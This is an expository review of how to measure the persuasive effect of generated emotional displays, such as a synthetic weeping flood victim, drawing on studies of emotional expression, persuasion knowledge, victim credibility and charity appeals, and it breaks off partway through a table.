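# Measuring the persuasive power of synthetic emotional expression in AI-generated messengers

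## What is being measured when an artificial messenger shows emotion

Synthetic emotional expression is the appearance of feeling in a face or voice produced by a generative model. Its persuasive power is what that appearance adds to the effect of the words. A campaign could print the sentence "The river took our house, and the town still has no flood wall," have a flat synthetic voice read it, or have a synthetic face speak it, either with a neutral expression or while weeping. If people who watched the weeping face were more willing to pay for a flood wall than people who read the printed sentence, the difference would not show how much the weeping added, because the video also added a face and a voice.

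Emotional expression probably accounts for only part of the difference in persuasion between a printed message and one delivered by a weeping face. Switching from print also adds a voice, someone to look at, and a pace that prevents skimming, any of which might persuade people without emotional expression.

### Display effect and medium effect

The messenger is the person, or apparent person, who delivers a message by text, voice, image or video. An affective channel is a route that carries emotion apart from the choice of words, chiefly the face and the tone of voice. With those two terms the gap between print and weeping face splits into two parts:

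Medium effect = outcome with the neutral face − outcome with the text

Display effect = outcome with the weeping face − outcome with the neutral face

The step from text to a neutral voice is also a medium effect. Invented numbers show why the effects of medium and emotion should be separated. Suppose average support for the flood wall, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 among readers, 51 among people who hear the flat voice, 54 among those who see the neutral face and 56 among those who see the weeping one. Researchers who compared only the text and the weeping face would find a six-point difference and attribute it all to emotion, although the tears added only two points. If support had been 52 with the weeping face, the tears would have lowered it by two points, even though the weeping video would still have been more persuasive than the text.

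Subtracting the response to a neutral version from the response to an emotional one doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the emotional display. A weeping face usually comes with a breaking voice, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of the face alone has to keep the soundtrack the same. People also react to missing emotion. *The Social Effects of Emotions* (Van Kleef and Côté, 2022), a review of how one person's expressions affect others, describes experiments in which one of two women suppressed her emotions while the pair discussed an upsetting topic. Her partner felt less rapport and less wish to affiliate with her. Someone who reports the loss of a home with a still face may likewise seem cold, and then part of the measured "display effect" is a negative reaction to the neutral version.

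### Displayed emotion, felt emotion and emotional words

Displayed emotion means the outward signs of an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. Distress, the most important display in what follows, covers sadness, fear and suffering, shown by signs such as a sad face, tears or a trembling voice. Psychologists disagree about how closely such signs track feelings. Some see tears as a readout of private distress, while others see them as a social signal of a wish for support, which a person may send without feeling distressed. Van Kleef and Côté argue that this dispute matters little for the effect on observers, since tears tend to invite consolation either way. If they are right, a messenger with no inner life can still affect observers by displaying emotion, and the methods psychologists developed using human faces also apply to artificial ones. However, what the audience *believes* about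 the feeling matters a good deal.

A display also differs from emotional wording. A speaker can say "This should frighten people" calmly, because it is a claim about how the audience ought to feel. "I am frightened" reports the speaker's own emotion, but in words. A voice that shakes while reading out a rainfall figure shows fear without emotional words. *The Persuasive Power of Emotions* (Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink, 2015) makes a similar distinction between its subject and older research on fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten the recipient. It studies how an emotion expressed by the source changes observers' attitudes.

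Most psychologists in this field count written statements of feeling as expressions. But measuring a display effect, in the sense used here, requires keeping the words fixed, and it is easy to change them by accident. In one experiment by Van Kleef and colleagues, 55 students watched a mock news bulletin in which an actor talked about the environmental group Greenpeace, either cheerfully or angrily. Opinions of Greenpeace fell by about 7 points out of 100 after the angry version and rose by about 4 after the happy one, though the rise alone could have been due to chance. The actor's last word also changed, from "happy" to "angry", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from that word and how much from his face and voice.

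### Two routes from a display to a changed mind

The standard account of how emotional displays work is van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information, which he introduced in *How emotions regulate social life* (2009). A display can lead the observer to feel an emotion or draw an inference, and either may change what the observer thinks or does.

The best known emotional reaction to a display is emotional contagion, in which the observer comes to feel the emotion on display. The textbook explanation is that viewers mimic a sad face without noticing, and signals from their own muscles then produce sadness. Van Kleef and Côté call the evidence for this sequence "mixed at best". In one study they review, participants who watched video clips of faces mimicked anger, disgust, happiness and sadness but caught only happiness and sadness, and mimicry did not account for the contagion. People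 also pick up moods over the telephone and from text messages, where they have no face to copy. They may do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place, or by taking the other's reaction as a guide to how bad things are. So contagion seems real, but it doesn't require a face. A researcher who finds that viewers are sad after a weeping video can't assume that the tears made them sad, because the words alone might have had the same effect. This is another reason to have the neutral version.

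Contagion is also narrower than "being moved". A viewer who responds to grief with compassion has been moved but has not caught the grief. Psychologists call this a complementary reaction, and a questionnaire that measures only sadness will not record it.

*Emotions as Agents of Social Influence* (Van Kleef, 2017) lists several ways that a feeling caught from someone else can persuade. When people judge something, they consult their mood and mistake it for a reaction to the thing itself. A mood also brings matching memories to mind. And someone saddened by another person's sadness may act generously to feel better, which would raise donations without changing any beliefs about flood walls.

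With inference, by contrast, an observer can reason backwards from an emotion to the circumstances behind it, because emotions arise from how people judge their circumstances. Sadness points to a loss that the person cannot undo, and fear points to a threat. In a classic experiment that van Kleef cites, infants used their mother's face to judge an apparent drop in the floor, and were more likely to cross it when she smiled than when she looked afraid. An adult who watches the weeping flood victim may conclude that she needs help (an inference about the speaker) or that floods in that town are worse than the council admits (an inference about the situation).

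In everyday cases the two routes shift attitudes in the same direction, which makes them hard to tell apart. Van Kleef and colleagues designed a study in which the two routes predicted opposite results. They gave 43 students a news article about a plan to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics, in which a Dutch Olympic official was either happy or sad about the plan. If readers catch the official's mood, the happy version should make them warmer towards bobsleighing. If they reason from the mood, the sad version should make them warmer, because people are sorry to lose things of value. The sad version produced more positive attitudes, with an average rating of 68 out of 100 against 54 for the happy version.

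This is weak evidence on its own, because the sample was small and the one-tailed result would have just missed the usual significance threshold in a two-tailed test. But a second experiment, with 101 students and two other topics, found stronger evidence of the same pattern and added a version with no emotion. Ratings were 57 after sadness, 46 after the neutral version and 43 after happiness, so the difference seems to come mostly from sadness.

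Both of those experiments expressed the emotion in writing. A third came closer to measuring a display effect. In it, 130 students read an interview about adding kite surfing to the Olympics. The text was the same for everyone, but the accompanying photograph showed the interviewed journalist looking either happy or sad. Ratings were 77 with the happy photograph and 63 with the sad one. Among students who had to remember a ten-digit telephone number while reading, the gap shrank to about two points, which is not a reliable difference. Van Kleef and colleagues take this as a sign that readers were reasoning from the face and lacked the capacity to do so when busy. That is plausible, but van Kleef acknowledges that the experiments never measured the reasoning directly. There was also no neutral photograph, so it is unclear whether the happy face raised the ratings, the sad face lowered them,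 or both.

Across the three experiments, sadness made attitudes toward its object more favorable twice and less favorable once. The direction depends on what the sadness is about, since regret at losing something implies that it is good, while regret at gaining it implies that it is bad. A study that averaged the two kinds of message could find no effect of displaying sadness, even if each kind had a large effect in opposite directions.

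Van Kleef's theory also predicts which route will dominate. Observers should rely more on inference when they have the time and motivation to think and when the emotion seems appropriate, and more on gut reactions when they are distracted or the display seems out of place. In one study he describes, participants imagined giving a coin to a charity collector who then stood waiting for more. When a photograph showed the collector looking disappointed, they were willing to more than double the gift. When the collector looked angry, they offered nothing extra, and several wanted their coin back. Participants judged the anger less appropriate than the disappointment, and that judgment statistically accounted for the difference in giving.

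Under the same theory, emotion should have similar kinds of effects whether it is expressed through face, voice, posture or text, though the size of the effects may differ. This is a useful starting guess for synthetic messengers, but the studies behind it mostly concern messengers the audience believed were human.

### Why a display can backfire

Tears move people partly because they seem involuntary. Once a viewer suspects that somebody added them for effect, the tears become evidence of an intent to influence the viewer instead of evidence of emotion.

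The usual framework for this comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. Consumers learn over time what advertisers want and which tactics they use, and they use this knowledge to cope with later attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as a literacy in common marketing tactics and a set of assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. The part of the model most relevant to tears is the "change-of-meaning principle". According to *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, an online summary of the article, people respond to an action in a fundamentally different way once they begin to recognize it as a tactic.

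A viewer at first takes the flood victim's tears as evidence of how much she has lost, but after becoming suspicious takes them as evidence of what the campaign wants from the viewer. Inferred manipulative intent is the belief that someone is showing an emotion in order to influence the audience. Contagion might well survive this belief, leaving the viewer both sad and resentful, and a study that measured only sadness would then record a success.

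Advertising research gives the model fair support. According to the meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people resist more and judge the marketer's actions less favorably, although the results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content and found that the labels raised persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered credibility and attitudes to the brand. But these studies are about commerce, where people expect to be sold something. A weeping stranger may arouse less suspicion than an advertisement, or much more, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size.

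There is some more direct evidence on faked emotion, though none of it involves tears. Van Kleef and Côté report that service workers who faked an emotion seemed less sincere to their peers and got poorer ratings from customers, and that people trusted and cooperated less with partners who showed false smiles or false anger.

Viewers may doubt that an emotion is real, and they may separately suspect the motive for showing it. A woman may cry sincerely, and the campaign may still pick the take with the most tears. Screens seem to encourage both reactions. In the six experiments reported in *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026), people were generally skeptical of emotional posts and quotations. The paper argues that a post looks less spontaneous when its author chose to share it with a large audience and could edit it first. By that reasoning, a generated video is at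 a disadvantage, since everything in it can be edited.

### Sincere and real

"Authentic" has two meanings that ordinary speech runs together. Perceived sincerity is the audience's belief that the messenger feels what is on display. Perceived realness is the belief that the face, voice or footage comes from an actual person and not from a generator. Andrews and colleagues group several judgments under perceived authenticity, among them whether the emotion is sincere, whether the person is trustworthy and whether the display matches what the person is feeling. All of them take for granted that there *is* a person. With generated messengers that assumption goes, and the facts can fall out in four ways:

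| | Someone feels the emotion | Nobody feels the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **An actual person appears** | A flood victim weeps while describing her lost home | A paid actor weeps on cue |
| **A generated face appears** | A victim who fears reprisals gives her account, and a generated face delivers it with grief that matches hers | A generator produces a weeping stranger for a story that nobody lived through |

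The actor is real but insincere, while the victim behind the generated face is sincere. Audiences see only the messenger's appearance, so they may place the messenger in any of the four cells, regardless of whether the person is real or the emotion sincere. Many viewers may mistake the generated stranger for a flood victim, and some will mistake the flood victim for a generated stranger.

The question "How authentic was this video?" does not separate these beliefs. One viewer may give a low rating because the crying looked forced and another because the skin looked synthetic, and the average combines the two complaints. These complaints may have different consequences. A viewer who thinks the tears are forced can still believe that the river destroyed the house, while one who thinks the woman does not exist has reason to doubt that too. Even the narrower question, "Does this person feel sad?",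 is ambiguous in the lower left cell, where a viewer who knows that the face is generated might answer for the face or for the woman behind it.

### What generators can now do

Users can now produce an emotional display by writing an instruction. *How do audio tags work with Eleven v3?*, a help page from the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, lists options such as crying, whispers and sighs, which users type in brackets into the script. ElevenLabs also offers sorrowful and nervous states, gulps, hesitation and stammering. Users can combine these, and one sample script moves from tiredness through a sigh to a nervous question and a gulp in a few short sentences. For the newer Eleven v4, ElevenLabs advertises "granular emotional control". Video generators take direction in prose, so a user can describe a speaker in tears along with the room and the light. A seller's page shows what customers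 can request, but researchers have to test whether listeners hear grief in the result.

Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, ran a test of this kind on politeness. They had 22 voices from Google and OpenAI read one 105-word script, ten times with an instruction to sound polite and formal and ten times with an instruction to sound casual. Human listeners could tell the two styles apart. A plain-language instruction can therefore change how a synthetic voice comes across without changing the words, which is what measuring a display effect requires. However, the polite readings were also slower by a very large margin, though the prompt never mentioned pace. An instruction to express grief could easily change the pace too, and the two versions would then differ in tempo as well as in emotion.

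## Choosing the outcome: belief, attitude, sharing or action

People who watch an AI-generated flood victim cry may become more certain that a flood destroyed her house. They may also support a flood wall more strongly, send the video to a friend, sign a petition or give money. A campaign would welcome any of these effects, but the crying could produce one without the others. Researchers therefore have to decide which effects count as persuasion before they can measure how much the crying adds.

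*Stories in Action*, a review of storytelling as a means of persuasion, defines beliefs as expectations about how likely different states of the world are, and attitudes as favorable or unfavorable evaluations. "The river destroyed that house" expresses a belief that an inspector could check. "The town should pay for a flood wall" expresses an attitude, and neighbors who agree about every detail of the flood can still disagree about the wall.

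Sharing, signing and giving are behaviors. Researchers can observe them or ask people what they would do, which is cheaper but records only people's predictions of their own behavior.

| Outcome | What it captures | Sample question or record | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that an event happened | How likely the viewer thinks it is | "Did the river destroy homes in this town?" | 1 (definitely did not happen) to 5 (definitely happened) |
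| Attitude to a policy | Support or opposition | "The town should build a flood wall." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Intention to share | The viewer's forecast of their own behavior | "How likely are you to share this video with a friend?" | 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely) |
| Observed sharing | Whether the viewer passes the message on, and with what comment | A working share button, or a post that the viewer writes | Shared or not; content of the post |
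| Signature or donation | Whether the viewer gives something up for the cause | A real petition, or a cash bonus to keep or donate | Signed or not; amount given |

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their confidence in a claim from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 52 to 58 on that scale might give the same answer both times on a five-point scale, so the finer scale is better at detecting small shifts.

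### Believing the event and supporting the policy

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured separately whether video is more believable than text and whether it is more persuasive. They used 72 authentic clips: 48 professionally made political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the main visuals, or receive nothing. They then answered one question for each outcome on a five-point scale.

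The table gives the advantage of video over the transcript, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Political ads (4,266 people) | Covid-19 clips (3,343 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Intention to share | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A standard deviation describes how widely answers spread. If one standard deviation were one point on the five-point scale, video would have raised belief by about a quarter of a point and agreement by about a tenth of a point. A researcher who measured only belief would have found an advantage for video roughly three times as large as its advantage on attitudes.

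Reading the transcript did shift participants' attitudes, raising agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the political ads and 0.14 for the Covid-19 clips compared with receiving nothing. Video raised agreement by about the same amount again, so both effects were small. The pattern also held for individual clips. Among the 72, the largest effect on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect on belief. The statistical model somewhat exaggerates this separation because it pulls each clip's estimate towards the average, but the separation still suggests that the result wasn't due to a few unusual clips.

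This was an effect of the medium, and Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't tell which features of video produced it. Still, their results give a reason to expect that an emotional display could also change belief and attitude by different amounts. Detecting the smaller effect would take more participants, about nine times as many if it is a third as large.

Their belief question also needs rewording for synthetic messengers. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, they asked how far participants believed that he "actually said" that public college should be free. Footage can be good evidence that someone made a claim without being any evidence that the claim is true. If the messenger is a generated flood victim, no real person said anything, so a viewer who recognizes the fake would correctly answer "definitely did not happen," but might still believe that the river had destroyed a hundred houses.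 Researchers should therefore ask whether participants believe the claim about the flood, rather than whether they believe the speech happened.

Since the clips were all authentic, believing them more also meant judging them more accurately. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, a set of experiments with 2,215 participants, found that sound and pictures made people better at recognizing both real speeches as real and fabricated ones as fabricated. A synthetic face could therefore make the audience less sure of a story than the same words in print would.

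### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Attitudes are easy to measure, and researchers often treat them as a guide to what people will do. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written persuasion generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points and also raised stated support for candidates who held the matching views. This suggests that attitude change can carry over to candidate support, but stated support is still a questionnaire answer and requires no action from the participant.

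Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used real petitions instead. In two experiments that collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, participants chatted by text with a current AI model for about seven minutes on average. For most participants, the model was instructed to persuade them to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to sign had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

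The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the 2026 one. In 2026 they also raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. In the 2025 experiment, participants also gave the sponsoring organization about 8 pence more from their bonus and were 11.3 percentage points less likely to switch the money they had raised to another charity. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned money for the organization, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

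More importantly for choosing an outcome, the versions of the conversation that won the most support in the 2025 experiment did not tend to win the most signatures, as they would have if attitudes were a good stand-in for action. The experiment had 15 versions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies.

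These correlations compare versions, so they mean that ranking the versions by attitude change would have been a poor way to find the one that gathered the most signatures. Individual participants who became more supportive of a cause may still have been more likely to sign.

Fifteen data points, let alone eight, make a weak test. With eight strategies, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. But two other findings make it unlikely that noise is the whole explanation. First, the versions from which people reported learning the most also changed attitudes the most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), so the attitude effects were precise enough to correlate with another measure. Reported learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Second, in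 the 2026 experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix all the techniques.

One of the eight strategies used vivid imagery to arouse empathy and moral outrage. It increased signing, but it wasn't among the top three. It relied on words to stir the participant's emotions, and no messenger appeared to feel anything, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a messenger's tears.

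The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the two outcomes involve different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. A resident who already wants the flood wall has little room to change their mind but may not yet have signed a petition. The researchers checked whether supporters had simply reached the top of the attitude scale and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics*, a study of emotional video advertisements, found a similar divide. The emotions that the ads evoked were associated with motivation to vote, donate or recommend the party, but this depended on whether the viewer already favored the party. The ads were less effective at winning over people from the other side.

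If weeping works like that, it could increase signatures from sympathizers without changing average support for the wall. A study that measured only attitudes would then miss the effect.

The audience's own emotions also cannot replace either measure, because a viewer can be upset by the flood video and still think the wall is a waste of money. *TikTok Isn't Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes an experiment in which people who used TikTok for a week showed more sadness, anxiety and anger, but said that the content had done little to change their political attitudes.

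### Passing the message on

Sharing matters because it determines how many people see a message. A video that persuades each viewer slightly less but reaches ten times as many people may win more support for the flood wall.

The best-known evidence that emotion helps messages spread comes from studies of written text. *What makes online content viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) found that newspaper readers were more likely to email articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady et al., 2017) found that people passed on tweets about contested political issues more often when the tweets contained more words that were both moral and emotional. Both findings concern the words of a message, not the face or voice delivering it, so the newspaper result doesn't show that a sad messenger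 discourages sharing.

Evidence from real platforms and experiments can also disagree. In the 2023 dissertation *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg found that political videos on Facebook attracted more interest and attention than text-based news articles. But when participants in an experiment chose what to view and share, they showed no consistent preference for video. The Facebook data better reflect what circulates, but because videos and articles there also differ in subject and source, the experiment is a better guide to the effect of format.

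Even when sharing increases, attitudes may not change. *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that the political scientists Carr-Glenn, Crowder and Slaughter ran during early voting in the 2024 US presidential election. About 1,200 people each watched one short video, either a nonpolitical clip of teenagers dancing or one of four real TikToks from the Harris campaign. All four campaign clips made people more willing to share what they had seen. Only one, a montage of more than a minute about Harris's platform, improved opinions of her, and none changed voting intentions overall.

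A campaign that judged its clips by sharing would have counted all four as successes. But the experiment can't show that emotion caused the sharing. The clips differed in length, topic, music and speaker, and people may just not have wanted to share footage of dancing teenagers. The sharing was also hypothetical, since participants answered a question about it outside the app.

Perceived genuineness is also an unreliable guide to sharing. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had an AI model relay a text to a fresh copy of itself a hundred times in a row and then write up the result for a human reader. They showed roughly 200 people a pair of emotional social media posts, one mild and one intense, either in the original wording or after the relay. On seven-point scales, the mild post's rating for genuineness fell from 5.25 to 3.72, and the intense post's from 6.02 to 4.74.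 Willingness to share the intense post didn't change, but willingness to share the mild one rose from 2.20 to 2.80, even though willingness to like or react to it fell from 4.03 to 2.99.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call the increase anomalous and suggest that the relayed post may have read as more polished. The increase could also be due to chance, since it was one surprising result among fourteen comparisons. The relay changed the wording as well as the emotion, and no face or voice was involved. Still, the result suggests that viewers may share a video of a weeping messenger even if they find the messenger fake.

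Another experiment also found different effects on likes and shares. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) had 203 adults rate mock social media posts and found that false content reduced engagement generally but not willingness to share.

What people write when they share matters too. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI model that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, about as much as one that argued against it lowered belief (12.1 points). But when participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking had a large positive impact on the posts, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect. Counting shares alone would miss this kind of difference, and it would count a post that ridicules the weeping woman as a success for her.

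Generated images of suffering already circulate widely. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, found unlabeled pictures of old people, amputees and infants, often captioned "No one ever blessed me." The popular AI-generated posts they reproduce each drew between 805,000 and 1.4 million engagements. Other subjects were a draw too. At least 43 of the Facebook pages in their sample posted generated houses or cabins, while 25 posted generated children. Engagement totals also combine different responses to a post and depend on Facebook's choices, since the site sometimes recommended such images to people who didn't follow the page.

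In *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi (2025) collected 146 apparently AI-generated images from 12 Facebook pages and, after removing suspected bots, analyzed 8,922 comments on them. Birthday wishes made up 22 percent of the comments, encouragement 20 percent and religious messages 17 percent. Many commenters seemed to be addressing a real person. But the comments can't establish how many users believed the images were real, how many were being ironic, or whether anyone's views changed, as Setionago (2026) points out in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*. Miskolczi also told Dolan (2026), for *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, that many people commented to feel less alone or to get a reply. A user who writes "God bless you" under a generated image of a widower might therefore be writing for the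 other commenters.

None of these studies randomly assigned a displayed emotion, kept the words the same and then recorded sharing, so they leave open whether people share a message more often because the messenger is crying. It would not be hard to test this directly by adding a neutral photograph and a working share button to the kite-surfing study by van Kleef and colleagues.

### A minimum set of outcomes

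A study of a weeping messenger should record at least four things, preferably in this order:

1. **A real action.** Right after the video, participants get the chance to sign a real petition or to donate part of a bonus. The cause has to exist even if the messenger doesn't, so an invented flood victim would have to speak for an actual flood charity. The bonus should be worth keeping, since a donation of a few pence costs people almost nothing.
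2. **An attitude.** Participants rate the same policy statement before and after the video, on a scale of at least seven points. The earlier rating also separates existing supporters from everyone else, which matters if tears mobilize the first group and leave the second unmoved.
3. **A sharing choice.** A working share button is best, with a record of any comment that people add. If that isn't practical, a question about intention is better than nothing, provided the results describe it as an intention.
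4. **A belief about the event.** The question asks whether the flood happened as described. It comes last because "Did this really happen?" may put the idea of fakery into people's heads and spoil their other answers.

A study that can measure only one outcome should measure the one its conclusion is about. Researchers who want to know whether synthetic grief raises money need to give participants a chance to donate. Studies that measure all four outcomes should report each separately, because a rise in signatures and a fall in belief could cancel out in an average.

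## What distress does when the messenger is human

Most evidence on how a messenger's distress affects an audience comes from experiments with human messengers. Researchers have tested whether people believe a crying victim's courtroom testimony more than a calm victim's, and whether people give more to charity when an advertisement shows a sad child rather than a neutral or happy one. Their results give researchers designing studies with synthetic messengers a rough idea of how large an effect to expect.

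### Tears and credibility

People tend to find crime victims more credible when the victims look distressed than when they look composed. Psychologists call this the emotional victim effect. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 experiments in which 3,128 people assessed a woman who had reported a rape. Distress raised her credibility by a "small to moderate" amount.

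By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one about 0.5. An experiment with two versions needs almost 400 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, but only 64 per version for a moderate one.

Selective publication probably doesn't explain the result. Nitschke and colleagues used a p-curve analysis to check whether the significant results bunch up just below the significance threshold, as they tend to when researchers keep trying analyses until one reaches significance. They also found no reliable difference between criminal justice professionals and prospective jurors, or between people who watched the woman and people who read about her.

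That last comparison matters for measuring a display effect. If reading that a woman cried raises her credibility as much as watching her cry, then most of the increase comes from knowing that she was distressed, and her face and voice add little. But with only 20 studies split between the two groups, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

The added credibility is unwarranted, since a complainant's demeanor isn't related to her honesty or accuracy. Some victims cry, some go numb, and some control what they show. In *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019), a University of Queensland press statement about the meta-analysis, Nitschke said that many complainants don't become distressed when they give evidence. She was particularly concerned that demeanor also influenced judges and police officers.

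The effect also appears with children. *Are sad children more believable?* (Rowsell and Colloff, 2021) reviewed eight studies with 2,148 participants and found that mock jurors rated child victims who looked sad as more credible. All eight studies recruited students, and two also included other adults.

The evidence that distress makes a messenger more credible is weaker for men. *Credibility judgments in context* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a male assault complainant's emotional display did not reliably affect his credibility, but whether he appeared in person or on video did. That experiment had only 81 participants, all law students, so it could have missed a small effect. *Complainant Gender Biases Jurors’ Judgments in Rape Cases* (2026) notes that observers typically find men who report rape less credible than women who do, though that gap is separate from how much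 tears would help men. A designer who gives the synthetic flood victim a male face in one version and a female face in another shouldn't assume that weeping will work equally well for both.

### Why people believe the tears

One explanation, known as expectancy violation, is that people expect a victim to behave in a certain way and distrust anyone who doesn't. On this account, a calm victim loses credibility, and tears add none by themselves. Another explanation is that distress arouses compassion, and people are more willing to believe someone they feel compassion for. These explanations apply the two routes in van Kleef's theory, inference and emotional reaction, to a witness.

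Some evidence supports expectancy violation. *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility* (Hackett, Day and Mohr, 2008) found no significant overall effect of a rape victim's emotional expressiveness, but the effect was stronger among observers who firmly expected victims to be emotional. An experiment by Ask and Landström (2010) found signs of both routes, as the emotional victim matched expectations better and evoked more compassion.

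*Credibility judgments in context* tested both routes with a different crime. An actress played a woman who said her boyfriend had hit her, and 172 Swedish police trainees assessed her account. In the emotional version she cried, looked down and hesitated over painful details. In the neutral version she said the same words in a steady voice. Some trainees saw her in person and others on video. The background file either agreed with her account or contradicted it on the time, the place and the type of violence.

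The trainees believed her more when she appeared in person and when her account matched the file. Crying raised her credibility by meeting their expectations, but compassion and the impulse to approach or avoid her lowered it and seem to have hidden that gain. A researcher who had compared only the average ratings might have concluded that the trainees didn't react to the tears.

The sample was large enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study may also have missed a smaller overall effect. The woman was an actress, so her distress was performed. To make the case look real, the researchers had a supposed witness support person accompany her. A performance can apparently meet people's expectations of a victim as long as they believe it is real, which is encouraging for using the same methods to study generated tears.

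The compassion route might depend on facial mimicry, and *Complainant emotional expressions and perceived credibility* (2018) tested this. Its 362 participants watched an emotional or unemotional rape complainant. Some were told to mimic her expressions, some were told not to, and the rest got no instructions. The complainant's emotion made no difference to how believable they found her, so the study did not replicate the emotional victim effect. However, participants who held back their own expressions believed her less, apparently because they were less able to understand what she was going through. Keeping one's face still also takes effort that may distract from listening, so this is weak evidence that mimicry itself produces belief.

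### When suffering turns observers against the victim

People sometimes react to suffering by thinking less of the sufferer. In a 1960s experiment by Lerner and Simmons, participants watched what they believed was a live video feed of a woman reacting with pain and anguish to electric shocks for wrong answers. She was an accomplice, and the video was a recording. Participants who thought the shocks would continue rated her character less favorably than those who thought the shocks were over.

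Psychologists call this victim derogation. The usual explanation, just-world theory, is that people need to believe everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief, and thinking less of the victim's character removes the threat.

In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020) pooled 55 studies of victim derogation, with 5,947 participants. On average, a more unjust outcome lowered ratings of the victim's character by 0.15 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). Even this may be too high, because the estimate dropped to 0.04 when they assumed that researchers had moderately favored results showing derogation, and it changed sign when they assumed a severe bias. They consider the severe case unlikely, since many of the 55 studies were unpublished or found no significant effect.

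Studies that used sound or pictures found effects about 0.3 standard deviations larger than studies that used text, a difference that matters more for video than the average does. But the older studies used the most vivid material and also found the largest effects, so the difference may instead reflect people becoming kinder to victims, or more careful about what they admit, since the 1960s.

Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments to separate vividness from age. In one, 561 people either watched security camera footage of a real robbery or assault or read an accurate description of it, then rated the victim "as a person" and as a person compared with themselves. The footage lowered ratings by 0.29 standard deviations on the comparative question but made almost no difference (0.04) on the plain one. Dawtry and colleagues suggest that people know they're supposed to be nice about victims,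 and that a comparison lets them express a lower opinion less openly.

The other experiment, with 801 people, used footage of a robber throwing a man to the ground and kicking him. Some participants were told that the man was a drug dealer and that his attacker came from a rival gang. The video made people think worse of the man only if they had not been told this. Just-world theory predicts this result, because a guilty man's suffering doesn't threaten the belief that the world is just. This time the plain question also detected the effect, which is a reason for some caution about the cover explanation.

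Both experiments measured the effect of the medium, not of the emotional display, so they can't show that a weeping victim loses more goodwill than a composed one. The outcome they measured also differs from credibility, since a viewer may believe every word of the flood victim's story and still decide that she should have known better than to live by a river. A study that measures only belief would miss this judgment, and a comparative question about the messenger's character would be easy to add.

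### Sad children in charity advertisements

*The Face of Need* (Small and Verrochi, 2009) is the study of giving that most later research responds to. Small and Verrochi put photographs of a boy and a girl in a kindergarten, each with happy, neutral and sad expressions, on fliers for childhood cancer research. Neither child looked ill. The words on the flier stayed the same, so the difference between the sad and neutral versions is a display effect in the strict sense, although it comes from a still photograph rather than a speaking face.

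The five studies had different participants, and only the first involved money. The other four measured sympathy, with ratings from 1 to 7 on items such as "compassionate", "worried" and "upset".

| Study | People | Outcome | Sad face | Neutral face | Happy face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | Average gift out of $10 | $2.49 | $1.38 | $1.37 |
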